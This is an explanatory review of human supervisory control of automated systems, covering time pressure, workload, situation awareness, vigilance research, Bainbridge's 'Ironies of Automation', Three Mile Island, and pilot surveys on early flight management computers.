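# Time pressure, workload and situation awareness as limits on human control of automated systems

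## The supervisor's work and the three limits on it

Supervisory control means controlling a process through a computer that does the moment-to-moment work. A person instructs the computer, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, and so do the operators of power stations, chemical plants and remotely monitored vehicles.

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* that a manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes a control loop, meaning that it reads its sensors, acts, and reads them again without waiting for the person. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger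 coming and presses a button to stop the doors from closing automatically.

Designers keep a person in automated systems because no one can foresee everything that might happen. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, argues that engineers are unlikely ever to build a complex system that never fails, so someone has to monitor the automation and be able to take over.

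Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a repeating cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Three of these steps have to happen while the process is running, often against a clock:

- Programming is giving the computer its instructions. Sheridan, in *Automation*, uses this word for the step that the earlier report calls instructing.
- Monitoring is watching the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and making small adjustments.
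- Intervening is breaking into the automatic operation to stop a task, start a different one or deal with an emergency by hand.

### A change of runway

Suppose an airliner is descending toward its destination under automated control when air traffic control assigns it a different runway. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes the handful of devices the crew must now work with.

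The flight management system is at the center. It is the cockpit computer into which pilots enter a route, and it can then steer the aircraft along that route. Each pilot uses it through a keypad unit (formally a control display unit), which has a keyboard and a small screen that shows one page of data at a time. A map display also shows the route as a line. A separate mode control panel has buttons for choosing how the automation will fly, and knobs for setting a target speed, heading, altitude or rate of descent.

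A mode is one of the ways an automated system can behave, and the system responds to the same input differently in each. In one mode an aircraft follows the whole programmed route, and in another it holds the heading set on the dial. The pilots' main attitude display, which shows the aircraft's bank and pitch, also shows which modes are active and which are waiting to engage. The crew have to read these indications because modes can change without anyone pressing a button, for instance when the aircraft reaches its target altitude.

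With the new runway, the crew have all three jobs to do. To program the change fully, they call up the right pages on the keypad unit, enter the new approach and check the new line on the map. They could instead dial a heading and an altitude into the mode control panel, which is much quicker, but the aircraft will then follow only those targets and the crew must supply the next ones. Sarter and Woods note that the fully programmed modes suit stretches of flight where plans rarely change, while the panel suits quick changes near an airport. Either way, the crew then monitor whether the aircraft is turning toward the new runway and which mode it is in. If it keeps heading for the old one, they intervene by selecting another mode or flying by hand.

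### Time pressure

Time pressure is the time the pending tasks require, compared with the time available for them. It can be written as a ratio:

time pressure = time required ÷ time available

In an illustrative case, the pilot working the keypad needs 20 seconds to hear and read back the new clearance, 60 to enter the approach, 25 to check it on the map, 30 to reset the speed, heading and altitude targets, and 15 to confirm the modes. These tasks take 150 seconds in total. If the aircraft is 120 seconds from the point where it must turn, the ratio is 150 ÷ 120 = 1.25, and 30 seconds of work will not fit.

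The crew must now drop, delay or rush something. If the pilot skips the map check and the mode check, the remaining tasks take 110 seconds and the ratio falls to 0.92. The crew could also ask the controller for a longer path to the runway. Thirty more seconds would bring the ratio down to exactly 1, leaving no time to correct a mistyped entry. Skipping the checks is the more tempting option because nothing visibly goes wrong when the pilot skips them.

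Aircraft designers have used this ratio to decide how many crew members a cockpit needs. Stone, Gulick and Gabriel describe the method used at the Douglas Aircraft Company in *Use of Task Timeline Analysis to Assess Crew Workload*. Analysts split a flight into segments, some lasting ten seconds and others more than twenty minutes. They listed every action in each segment, down to moving a hand to a switch, and took its duration from stopwatch readings, mock-up trials, video of real flights or published data. They then divided the total time for these actions by the length of the segment. Stone, Gulick and Gabriel write that an overloaded crew omits some functions and performs others badly.

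The method is known to overstate load because it adds up all the actions as if they happened one after another, although people can listen while setting a switch. A calculated load of 1.25 may therefore be lower in practice. Stone and colleagues partly correct for this by also counting the load separately on the eyes, each hand, the feet, and speech and hearing. A pilot may have a hand free while the eyes are fully occupied. The calculation also depends on the list of tasks, and time spent puzzling over an unexpected mode is hard to list in advance.

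### Workload

Stone and colleagues call their ratio "workload", but it measures only time. Workload in the wider sense is the share of a person's limited mental and physical capacity that the current tasks take up, which is close to Eggemeier's definition in *Workload Metrics for System Evaluation*. Someone who has all afternoon to do a difficult calculation has a high workload but little time pressure.

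Researchers disagree about how distinct time pressure and workload are in practice. *Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load*, a study using simulated air traffic control, proposes that the load on a person comes directly from the time needed to process the information divided by the time allowed for the decision. In this model, a harder problem adds load because it takes longer to think through. This is plausible for a controller with a queue of decisions, but it accounts less well for the frustration or physical strain that people also report as part of their workload.

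Researchers usually measure workload by asking the people who did the task. In the NASA Task Load Index, which Hart and Staveland introduced in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how much time pressure they felt), their own performance, effort and frustration. They mark each rating on a 12-centimeter line, and the researcher converts the mark to a number up to 100. People also compare all 15 possible pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings.

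Imagine that our pilot gives these answers after landing:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal demand | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1,055, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of about 70. A plain average of the six ratings would be 54. Many researchers use the plain average because it is easier. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies, 29 of which had compared the two versions. The plain average was sometimes more sensitive than the weighted one, sometimes less and sometimes the same.

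No outside standard exists for checking such a score. Hart and Staveland tested the index on six men doing 13 laboratory tasks, and the six scales together accounted for 78 to 90 percent of the variation in the men's own ratings of overall workload. That is good evidence that the scales cover what people mean by workload, but it does not show how much workload is too much. Writing nearly two decades later, Hart thought a general "redline" was still a long way off.

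Another weakness is that people usually give their ratings afterward, from memory, and Hart and Staveland point out that each moment's experience replaces the last. One score for a whole descent may be a poor measure of the worst two minutes. They also observe that people can reduce the workload they feel by dropping tasks or lowering their standards. Our pilot, who skipped both checks, might honestly report a moderate workload. A low score therefore needs to be read alongside a record of what the person did.

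### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is perceiving what matters in the situation, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Mica Endsley gives this definition in a chapter of Gilson, Garland and Koonce's conference volume *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*. In the descending airliner, the crew perceive that the aircraft is holding a heading. They understand that it is therefore no longer following the route in the flight management system. They project that it will fly past the turn for the new runway unless they act.

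Endsley's method of measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The researcher stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the operator questions such as what the aircraft's altitude is, which mode is controlling the descent, and whether the aircraft will be low enough at the next point on the route. The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's own data. Operators can't easily prepare by memorizing one or two readings, because the stops are unpredictable and the questions cover everything an operator ought to know.

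SAGAT seems to be the best-supported method of measuring situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found 38 different tools in use and the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, along with complaints that it is awkward to use. The method requires stopping the task, which is impossible in a real aircraft and interrupts the work under study even in a simulator. The questions also test what a person remembers once the screens go blank, so a pilot who doesn't remember the exact altitude, but knows where to look and would have looked in time, loses a mark for something that may not matter.

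Researchers who cannot stop the task often ask operators to rate their own awareness instead. Endsley objects that operators don't know what they have missed, so the ratings probably measure confidence. A crew who felt sure that the aircraft was turning toward the new runway would rate their awareness highly even if it wasn't.

### Response time and errors

The obvious measures of intervention are how long people take to respond and how often they respond wrongly. In the runway example, response time would run from when the aircraft missed its turn to when a pilot selected a new heading. A simulator can record both measures automatically, without asking pilots for their opinions.

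A response time covers several steps, so the total doesn't show where the delay occurred. In a ten-second response, the operator may take eight seconds to notice the problem and two to act, or one second to notice and nine to work out what the automation was doing. The first case calls for a better alarm and the second for a clearer display. Endsley's chapter adds that a slow response can be a choice. In one kind of test, a researcher removes an item from the display and times the operator's reaction, but a sensible operator may notice at once and deal with more urgent work first.

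Good results can also be misleading, because a crew may misunderstand the situation and still press the right button by chance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a statistical synthesis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance. This is roughly what one would expect if performance also depends on skill, luck and the difficulty of the decision.

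### How the limits feed one another

The three limits are hard to treat separately because each can make the others worse. A rushed person checks fewer displays, understands less, and then needs more time to decide.

Skipping the mode check, for example, saved 15 seconds. Suppose that a minute before the next deadline, with 45 seconds of ordinary tasks left (a ratio of 0.75), the crew find that the aircraft isn't descending. Working out why takes 40 seconds. The ratio is now 85 ÷ 60, or about 1.4, so the crew are even shorter of time than at the 1.25 that led them to skip the check. According to the introduction to Gilson and colleagues' volume, the conference's participants generally agreed that situation awareness can be fragile and takes time to rebuild.

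Workload and awareness may not have a fixed relationship. Hart's survey found studies in which the two rose together, others in which one rose as the other fell, and others with no correlation. These findings don't necessarily conflict. A pilot who works harder to check more displays may gain awareness, but only until they have no capacity left for checking.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people watch simulated self-driving cars and drones for approaching hazards. The drones were harder to monitor, with 14 possible hazard positions at three heights against eight on the ground, and people reported more workload and less awareness when watching them. But these were self-ratings, on a scale whose usual formula subtracts the demands of the situation from the awareness score, so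 a harder task lowers the score almost by definition. People's ratings of their own understanding also fell, which is stronger evidence of a link between workload and awareness. A vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was raised overall awareness ratings without adding workload, so the relationship between workload and awareness is not fixed.

### Why the average can fall while the peak rises

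Automation mostly takes over steady work, such as holding a course and an altitude, that would otherwise occupy a pilot throughout the flight. It also adds programming and checking, which bunch together whenever the plan changes. Sarter and Woods observe that this added work tends to fall in the busiest or most critical periods, a pattern for which the psychologist Earl Wiener coined the term "clumsy automation".

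A made-up 30-minute descent illustrates the effect, using the time ratio as a rough measure of workload. A pilot flying by hand might be busy for 60 percent of the 28 quiet minutes and 90 percent of the two minutes during a runway change, an average of 62 percent. With the automation steering, the pilot might be busy for only 30 percent of the quiet minutes, but the runway change now includes keypad work and would take 125 percent of the time available. Although average workload falls to about 36 percent, the pilot no longer has time to handle the runway change.

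The automated descent has the lower average workload and is easier for 28 of the 30 minutes, but the average doesn't show how busy the other two are. Stone and colleagues had their program report workload for each segment as well as the average for the flight, and they looked for peaks that might overload a pilot's eyes or hands. The quiet minutes are also a risk, because a person with little to do for a long time may stop watching closely, and may then have to start the two busy minutes by finding out what the aircraft is doing.

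## From vigilance tests to "Ironies of Automation", 1948 to 1983

Wiener and Curry (1980) remarked in *Flight-Deck Automation* that papers on the subject tended to open with two almost mandatory statements. The first was that automatic devices would handle moment-to-moment control while a person watched for failures and took over when necessary. The second was that people are not very good at watching for failures. Wiener and Curry agreed with both, even though together they give people a job they are expected to do badly.

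### Mackworth's clock

Evidence that people are poor at keeping watch dates back to the Second World War. British radar operators on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips from German submarines the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

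*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the test that Mackworth published in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white dial in equal jumps, one every second. Now and then it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one jump in 100. PsyToolkit, a website for running psychology experiments, puts it at just over half a percent, which would fit 12 skips in 30 minutes.

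Detections fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. This decline in detecting rare signals during a watch is called the vigilance decrement. People who took a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the fall. Some participants waited for a telephone message while they watched the clock. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. Others had a second display on which an aircraft entered a "danger zone" after an hour, when they were supposed to be on high alert and expect more skips, but this made no difference. The telephone call therefore probably worked because it interrupted the watch rather than because it encouraged participants. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, gives the same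 explanation and adds that telling people how well they were doing also helped.

The decrement is moderate. The review reproduces curves from three laboratories, each covering 80 minutes or more. In the first, detections fell from about 85 percent to 75 percent, and in the other two from around 70 percent to slightly above 50 percent. Even at the start, people in the first laboratory missed about 15 percent of signals, which is a concern when someone is watching for a single dangerous failure.

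### Seeing less or reporting less

Mackworth's main measure was the share of skips that people reported. A missed skip could mean that the person no longer saw the difference between a skip and a normal jump, or that they had a suspicion and kept quiet. In the early 1960s psychologists began to separate the two using signal detection theory, which takes account of false alarms as well as correct detections. Its measure of sensitivity, written d′, is

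d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. These invented figures show how the same fall in detections can have two explanations:

| | Signals detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 2.3% | 1.0 − (−2.0) = 3.0 |
| Later, if the person is more cautious | 69% | 0.6% | 0.5 − (−2.5) = 3.0 |
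| Later, if the person is less sensitive | 69% | 2.3% | 0.5 − (−2.0) = 2.5 |

The first two studies to apply the theory disagreed. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive. Mackworth and Taylor had replaced the jumping clock with one whose hand moved smoothly and occasionally paused. When Jane Mackworth compared the two clocks in 1968, sensitivity fell only on the smooth one. The field's most famous result, which came from the jumping clock, therefore seems not to be a loss of sensitivity.

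Many researchers in the 1970s concluded that growing caution explained most of the decrement. Parasuraman argued in 1979 that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. However, a 1995 statistical synthesis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, with a median effect size of 0.55. The 2025 review questions these losses, partly because false alarms are so rare in many of the studies that sensitivity is hard to estimate. Jerison and Pickett raised a simpler possibility in 1963, that people stop looking. Someone who daydreams for five minutes reports no signals and no false alarms, which can easily look like a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity when the formulas are applied.

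The explanation matters because the remedies differ. A brighter signal helps a person who can't tell signals from background, but someone looking out of the window needs a sound instead.

It is also unclear how far the clock test applies to a cockpit or control room, where there is more to look at. Jerison gave people three displays to watch, and their detections fell from the first signal onward. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the problem "perplexing", and half an hour is not a fixed limit on human attention.

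### Errors under heavy workload

Ruffell Smith (1979), in *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors, vigilance, and decisions*, studied airline crews with too much to do, whereas vigilance tests study people with too little. Twenty crews of three men each flew a complete trip in a Boeing 747 simulator. The first leg, from Washington to New York, was routine. On the second, toward London, an engine fault forced the crew to shut the engine down and decide where to land. They also had to cope with a hydraulic failure, bad weather and interruptions from the cabin.

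Crews made more errors on average under the higher workload, but the number varied widely between crews. Heart rate did not explain the increase. Errors correlated with the recorded vigilance times and with the number of days since the crew had last flown. The correlation with days since the last flight may mean that skill fades quickly without practice, but it does not establish the cause. The study also cannot show which of the problems on the second leg caused the extra errors, because they occurred together and always after the easy leg.

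These cockpits had autopilots but no flight management system like the one in the runway example. Crews could clearly be overloaded without one, so heavy workload and errors in a later aircraft aren't proof that the system caused them.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew a different lesson from Ruffell Smith's crews. A person who controls something by hand often sees the result within a few seconds and can correct a mistake, but automatic equipment may give no such feedback. Wiener and Curry describe a crew in the southern hemisphere who entered their starting position into the navigation computer as a northern latitude. Neither the crew nor the computer detected the error until after takeoff, and the crew had to turn back because they could not reset the system in flight.

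### The first minutes at Three Mile Island

Early on the morning of March 28, 1979, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and within about eight seconds the reactor shut itself down. So far the automatic systems had worked as intended. But the relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

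A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve's actuator was receiving power, not whether the valve had moved. When the light went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and forced more water into the reactor. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The level was rising, and they had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so about four and a half minutes into the accident they drastically cut the emergency flow. But the reactor was short of water, and the level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank.

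The presidential commission that investigated the accident reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Unlike Mackworth's subjects, who waited for a pointer to skip, the operators had plenty of signals. They perceived the rising level correctly but misunderstood what it meant, so they projected the wrong danger.

Time pressure explains only part of this. The first few minutes were frantic, but more than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, and by then the core was badly overheating. The operators had time to work out what was wrong but held on to the wrong explanation. The emergency pumps were also working correctly until the operators intervened, so the accident doesn't fit the usual picture of a person rescuing a failed machine.

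### Wiener and Curry's doubts

With cheap microprocessors, engineers could automate most of what pilots did. Wiener and Curry thought engineers should first ask whether each function should be automated, and suspected that cockpits might already have more automation than was best for safety.

They acknowledged the benefits of automation. After Congress required airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system in 1974, far fewer aircraft flew into terrain, despite false alarms that annoyed pilots. Automation could also save fuel, and at one large US airline a 3 percent saving could have raised profits by 23 percent.

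Their doubts came from accident and incident reports. One involved a Nord 262, a small airliner, leaving Los Angeles. Its engines had a device that sensed a loss of power during takeoff and automatically feathered the propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. It was meant to stop a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the propeller of a healthy right engine. This led the crew to make the mistake the device was meant to prevent. They shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

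In another accident, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was flying on autopilot near Miami on a clear night in December 1972 while the crew tried to fix a landing-gear light. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. The cockpit voice recorder picked up an altitude alert, but the crew did not react, and they flew into the ground without noticing that they had left their altitude. This was hardly a vigilance decrement in Mackworth's sense, because the crew had more to do than usual and had handed the flying to the autopilot so that they could work on the light.

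A third crew was taking off from Denver in a DC-9 when they got a false stall warning. At about 150 knots, they had a split second to choose between stopping and taking off in an aircraft that might not fly. They chose to stop and ran off the end of the runway. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before, but Wiener and Curry thought the crew had little choice but to believe this one.

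Wiener and Curry also heard from airline trainers that copilots lost flying skill on the most automated jets. One training manager had doubled the en route training time for copilots who moved from the L-1011 to captain the older Boeing 707, because they had become inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months. No accident report had yet listed this loss of skill as a cause.

Stories like these show how automation can go wrong, but not how often it does, and people don't write reports about flights on which the autopilot prevented an accident. The ground proximity warning system had the closest thing to before-and-after figures, and they were favorable. Wiener and Curry had good reason to ask their question, but much weaker reason to suspect that automation had already gone too far.

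### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and other industrial processes. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to remove them, but must still leave them the tasks nobody knows how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little support for doing them. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and she devoted most of her argument to explaining why both are so hard.

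**Skills fade without use.** Studies from the early 1970s compared how experienced operators and beginners moved a process to a new setting. The experienced operators did it smoothly with very few actions, while the beginners overshot and made the process swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge inferred that an expert who has spent years watching a machine may now perform like a beginner. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. A takeover usually happens when something is already wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. The experiments compared experts with beginners, so the claim about experts who have stopped practicing went beyond them, although the trainers' reports in Wiener and Curry are consistent with it.

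**Operators need time to build a working picture of the process.** Those who control a plant by hand know its current readings, and they also remember what they have predicted and decided and what they intend to do next. Bainbridge reported that they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency has no such time to prepare, and if they must act quickly, they can act only on minimal information.

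This step matters most for the rest of the subject, and in 1983 the evidence for it was an observation about shift changes. The early arrivals suggest that operators found the extra time worthwhile, but they don't show how much worse an operator performs with five minutes of preparation, or with none. People who take over a task from automation may perform it more slowly or less well, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Most experiments on it came later.

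**People can't reliably watch for rare failures, so plants need alarms.** Bainbridge relied on Mackworth but overstated the result when she called it "impossible" to keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. Even on a more modest reading, alarms are needed, because a plant can't rely on someone who misses a quarter of the signals. But with an audible alarm, someone must still notice when the alarm itself has failed. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

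Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that nothing looks unusual until the system can no longer compensate. Bainbridge's rule was that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which the relief valve at Three Mile Island had not done.

**People can't check a computer that makes decisions better than they do.** If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time to verify it, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, that judgment is a poor test of the computer's answer.

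This argument is logical and needs no experiment, but its conclusion that the monitor has "an impossible task" seems too strong. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A crew can see that the aircraft is turning toward the wrong runway without redoing the route calculation. The argument is strongest where a bad decision looks much like a good one until its consequences appear. Where people must follow the details, Bainbridge suggested making the computer decide by a method and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.

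**Automating the easy parts of an operator's job can make the hard parts harder.** Routine control keeps operators in practice and up to date on the state of the process. Operators who no longer do it face rare emergencies without that practice or current knowledge. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training. She suggested measures such as a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that wasn't possible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

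### Matching the response to the speed of failure

Bainbridge's practical advice depends largely on the time budget, the time between the first warning and the deadline for acting. The machine should stop itself if stopping the process is simple and cheap. The harder cases are processes that someone has to stabilize before they can be stopped, such as an aircraft in flight.

| Time available | Recommended response | Conditions |
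|---|---|---|
| A few seconds, with no earlier warning | Automatic | It must be reliable whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process. |
| Longer, but too short for diagnosis | Rehearsed manual actions that buy time | Operators need frequent practice in a realistic simulator, and the training must cover every category of failure. |
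| Several minutes | Manual diagnosis and shutdown | The process must be safe to leave alone while the operator thinks. |

In the middle case, a person may not have time for all the actions. Suppose a failure requires eight actions of five seconds each and the time budget is 30 seconds. The time ratio is 40 ÷ 30, or about 1.3. Automating two of the actions reduces it to exactly 1, and automating a third leaves five seconds to spare. Bainbridge advised automating as many actions as necessary and having a highly practiced operator do the rest.

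These rules follow from the argument about the working picture, but Bainbridge did not test them. Three Mile Island suggests that they are incomplete. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, as the first rule requires. The leak then developed slowly enough for the operators to diagnose it, but they trusted a misleading light, so the extra time did not help them.

### The experiments on computer help

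Bainbridge had some experimental evidence on what happens when a computer shares the work, but it was mixed. In a study Ephrath reported in 1980, people performed worse with a computer aid. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer was extra work. Ephrath and Young found in 1981 that people controlled a single thing better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had many things to control. Bainbridge took this to mean that automation is most useful when workload is high.

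That qualifies the more pessimistic parts of the argument, and it is in some tension with Wiener's idea of clumsy automation. They can both be true if the effect on workload depends on the kind of help the automation gives. An autopilot that holds a course frees the pilot's hands and eyes, but an automated adviser takes up more of the pilot's time if every suggestion needs checking.

Johannsen and Rouse found something similar when they asked pilots how deeply they had planned ahead. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, pilots reported more planning with the autopilot on, probably because they no longer had to steer while thinking. When the problem was in the surrounding conditions, they reported less planning with it on, presumably because the autopilot was already dealing with those conditions. The results rely on pilots' own accounts, but they suggest that the same device can help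 or discourage planning, depending on the kind of problem.

People also didn't always accept help when they most needed it. Sinaiko observed in 1972 that operators let the computer assign the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

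## Cockpit computers and work in the busiest phases of flight, 1982 to 1996

From 1982, airline pilots on ordinary flights could choose whether to use a computer's help, much as Sinaiko's operators could. The Boeing 767 entered service that year with a flight management system that could steer it from shortly after takeoff until it had slowed down on the runway. The closely related 757 soon followed. Pilots of these two aircraft supplied much of the early evidence on whether the new cockpits made their work easier.

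### What the computers promised

Manufacturers expected different benefits from different equipment. Harty Stoll of Boeing listed them at a 1989 meeting whose charts appear in NASA's *Aviation Safety/Automation Program Conference* (1990). He expected flight management computers to give pilots a map, save fuel and reduce errors. He attributed lower workload instead to the autopilot and to the automatic control of systems such as fuel and electrical power, which let airlines fly with two pilots and no flight engineer. Boeing's normal checklists shrank from 107 items on older 747s to 34 on the 747-400. Cockpit automation as a whole could therefore reduce a crew's work even if the flight management system added to it at certain moments.

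The system suited work that pilots could do in advance. Chandra (1989) explains in *An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft* that a crew could type in the complete route before leaving the gate. During the flight, the computer combined this route with measured winds and temperatures to predict fuel use and arrival times. Because the aircraft is standing still at the gate, both pilots can check the entries, and correcting a mistake takes about a minute.

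Air traffic controllers often change the route after takeoff. Chandra saw little difficulty with this in cruise, when crews have time to spare. Near an airport, crews are already busy, and a change leaves one pilot typing the new route into the computer while the other flies, so neither is free to look out for other aircraft.

### A new runway on the way into Denver

In one of Chandra's scripts for a simulator experiment, a flight bound for Denver receives a late change. The crew expects to land on runway 17 Left. The controller then tells them to turn left to a heading of 100 degrees, fly direct to the Thurman radio beacon when able, follow two airways through a second beacon at Kiowa, and expect runway 35 Right, which is the same runway approached from the opposite end.

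The durations below are illustrative, and assume that two pilots share the work.

| Seconds | Pilot on the radio and keypad | Pilot flying |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Hears the clearance and writes it down | Listens while flying |
| 15–30 | Reads it back to the controller | Dials in heading 100 and starts the turn |
| 30–40 | Finds the route page | Watches the turn |
| 40–85 | Enters the beacons, airways and runway | Flies and adjusts the speed |
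| 85–110 | Checks the new line on the map against the paper chart | Looks down to check it too |
| 110–115 | Executes the change | Selects the mode that follows the route and confirms it |

Chandra divides the task into delivery, comprehension (which ends with a correct readback) and programming, which here take 15, 15 and 85 seconds. Most steps have to wait for the one before. For example, the pilots cannot check a route until one of them has entered it. A second pilot therefore shortens the job less than one might expect.

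The crew also have to answer radio calls. If the controller calls after 60 seconds with a new altitude, hearing the call and reading it back takes 10 seconds, and finding the right place on the keypad page takes another 5. The crew then execute the route change at 130 seconds instead of 115. At a ground speed of 300 knots, the aircraft has flown almost 11 nautical miles by then.

This clearance is relatively easy to follow because it starts with a heading, which a pilot can dial in at once. If the controller had cleared the flight straight to Thurman with no heading, the aircraft would have kept flying in the old direction until someone had entered the beacon or worked out roughly where to point the aircraft.

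### Wiener's Boeing 757 crews

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of 757 crews at two US airlines, who were asked to compare the aircraft with those they had flown before. The crews were enthusiastic about the 757 but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener's summary at a NASA conference was that "workload may be increased or decreased". The new cockpit reduced visible physical work but required more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives.

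Two other findings were that crews spent less time with their heads up near airports, and that air traffic control there limited their use of the aircraft's features, especially automatic climbs and descents along a programmed path.

The "mixed feelings" reflected a split among pilots. Wiener asked them whether they agreed that automation doesn't reduce total workload, because there is more to monitor. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, by Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, reports that the answers fell into two distinct groups of nearly equal size, one agreeing and one disagreeing. An average would have been misleading. If 50 pilots score a statement 2 out of 5 and 50 score it 4, the mean is a neutral 3, which no pilot chose.

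Hutchins and colleagues put 15 of Wiener's 36 statements to pilots at another airline in 1998 and received 562 usable replies. These pilots had more experience with automated aircraft than Wiener's and were somewhat more inclined to think that automation reduced workload. Their mean response to the statement that it didn't reduce workload was 2.69. Among them, pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were more likely to see a benefit. Part of the earlier split may therefore have come from differences in how used to the system pilots were.

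But experience doesn't explain everything. Pilots again fell into two groups on whether they spent more time setting up the automation than they would have spent flying by hand or with a simple autopilot. Wiener's pilots had leaned toward disagreeing, while the 1998 pilots leaned toward agreeing, even though the more experienced pilots in the 1998 group tended to disagree more. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that the two airlines may have had different policies, or that denser traffic may have forced pilots to do more programming in flight. The second explanation fits the Denver example well, but the survey provides no way to distinguish them.

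Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that help when work is light and add work when it is heavy. Identifying such a system requires asking about workload in each phase of flight separately, because a question about total workload can't show when the system helps and when it adds work.

### Chandra's survey, phase by phase

Chandra, then a graduate student at MIT, sent a questionnaire to 250 United Airlines pilots. Only 46 returned it, and some of them had flown their new aircraft only in a simulator. Because so few replied, the sample may well overrepresent pilots with strong views. Of those who replied, 82 percent preferred aircraft with a flight management computer.

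The pilots rated how the computer changed their workload in each of six phases, on a scale from 1 (less work) through 3 (no change) to 5 (more work). On average they reported less work in every phase after takeoff, with the largest reduction in cruise. Work on the ground did not fall, because the system requires more planning there. Taken at face value, these ratings count against the idea of clumsy automation, because the average pilot thought the computer helped even during departure and arrival, the busiest phases.

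The written comments, however, indicated that the computer could add work near the airport. One pilot gave two ratings for the area around the airport instead of one: less work "when programmed ahead of time" and more work "with last minute changes". Another wrote that the computer reduced work in cruise, "where you have lots of time anyhow", and increased it on departure and arrival. United already prohibited its crews from reprogramming the computer below 10,000 feet.

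How often did such changes happen? Estimates varied, but they centered on 20 to 30 percent of departures and arrivals having at least one amended clearance that the pilots had to enter. This makes the ratings and the comments easier to reconcile. Suppose a pilot would rate an undisturbed arrival 2 and an amended one 4, and that a quarter of arrivals are amended. The pilot's average is then

(0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 4) = 2.5

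which still counts as a reduction in workload. Even if every amended arrival earned the worst possible rating of 5, the average would reach only 2.75. With these assumptions, no average rating could have revealed the problem, however bad the amended arrivals were.

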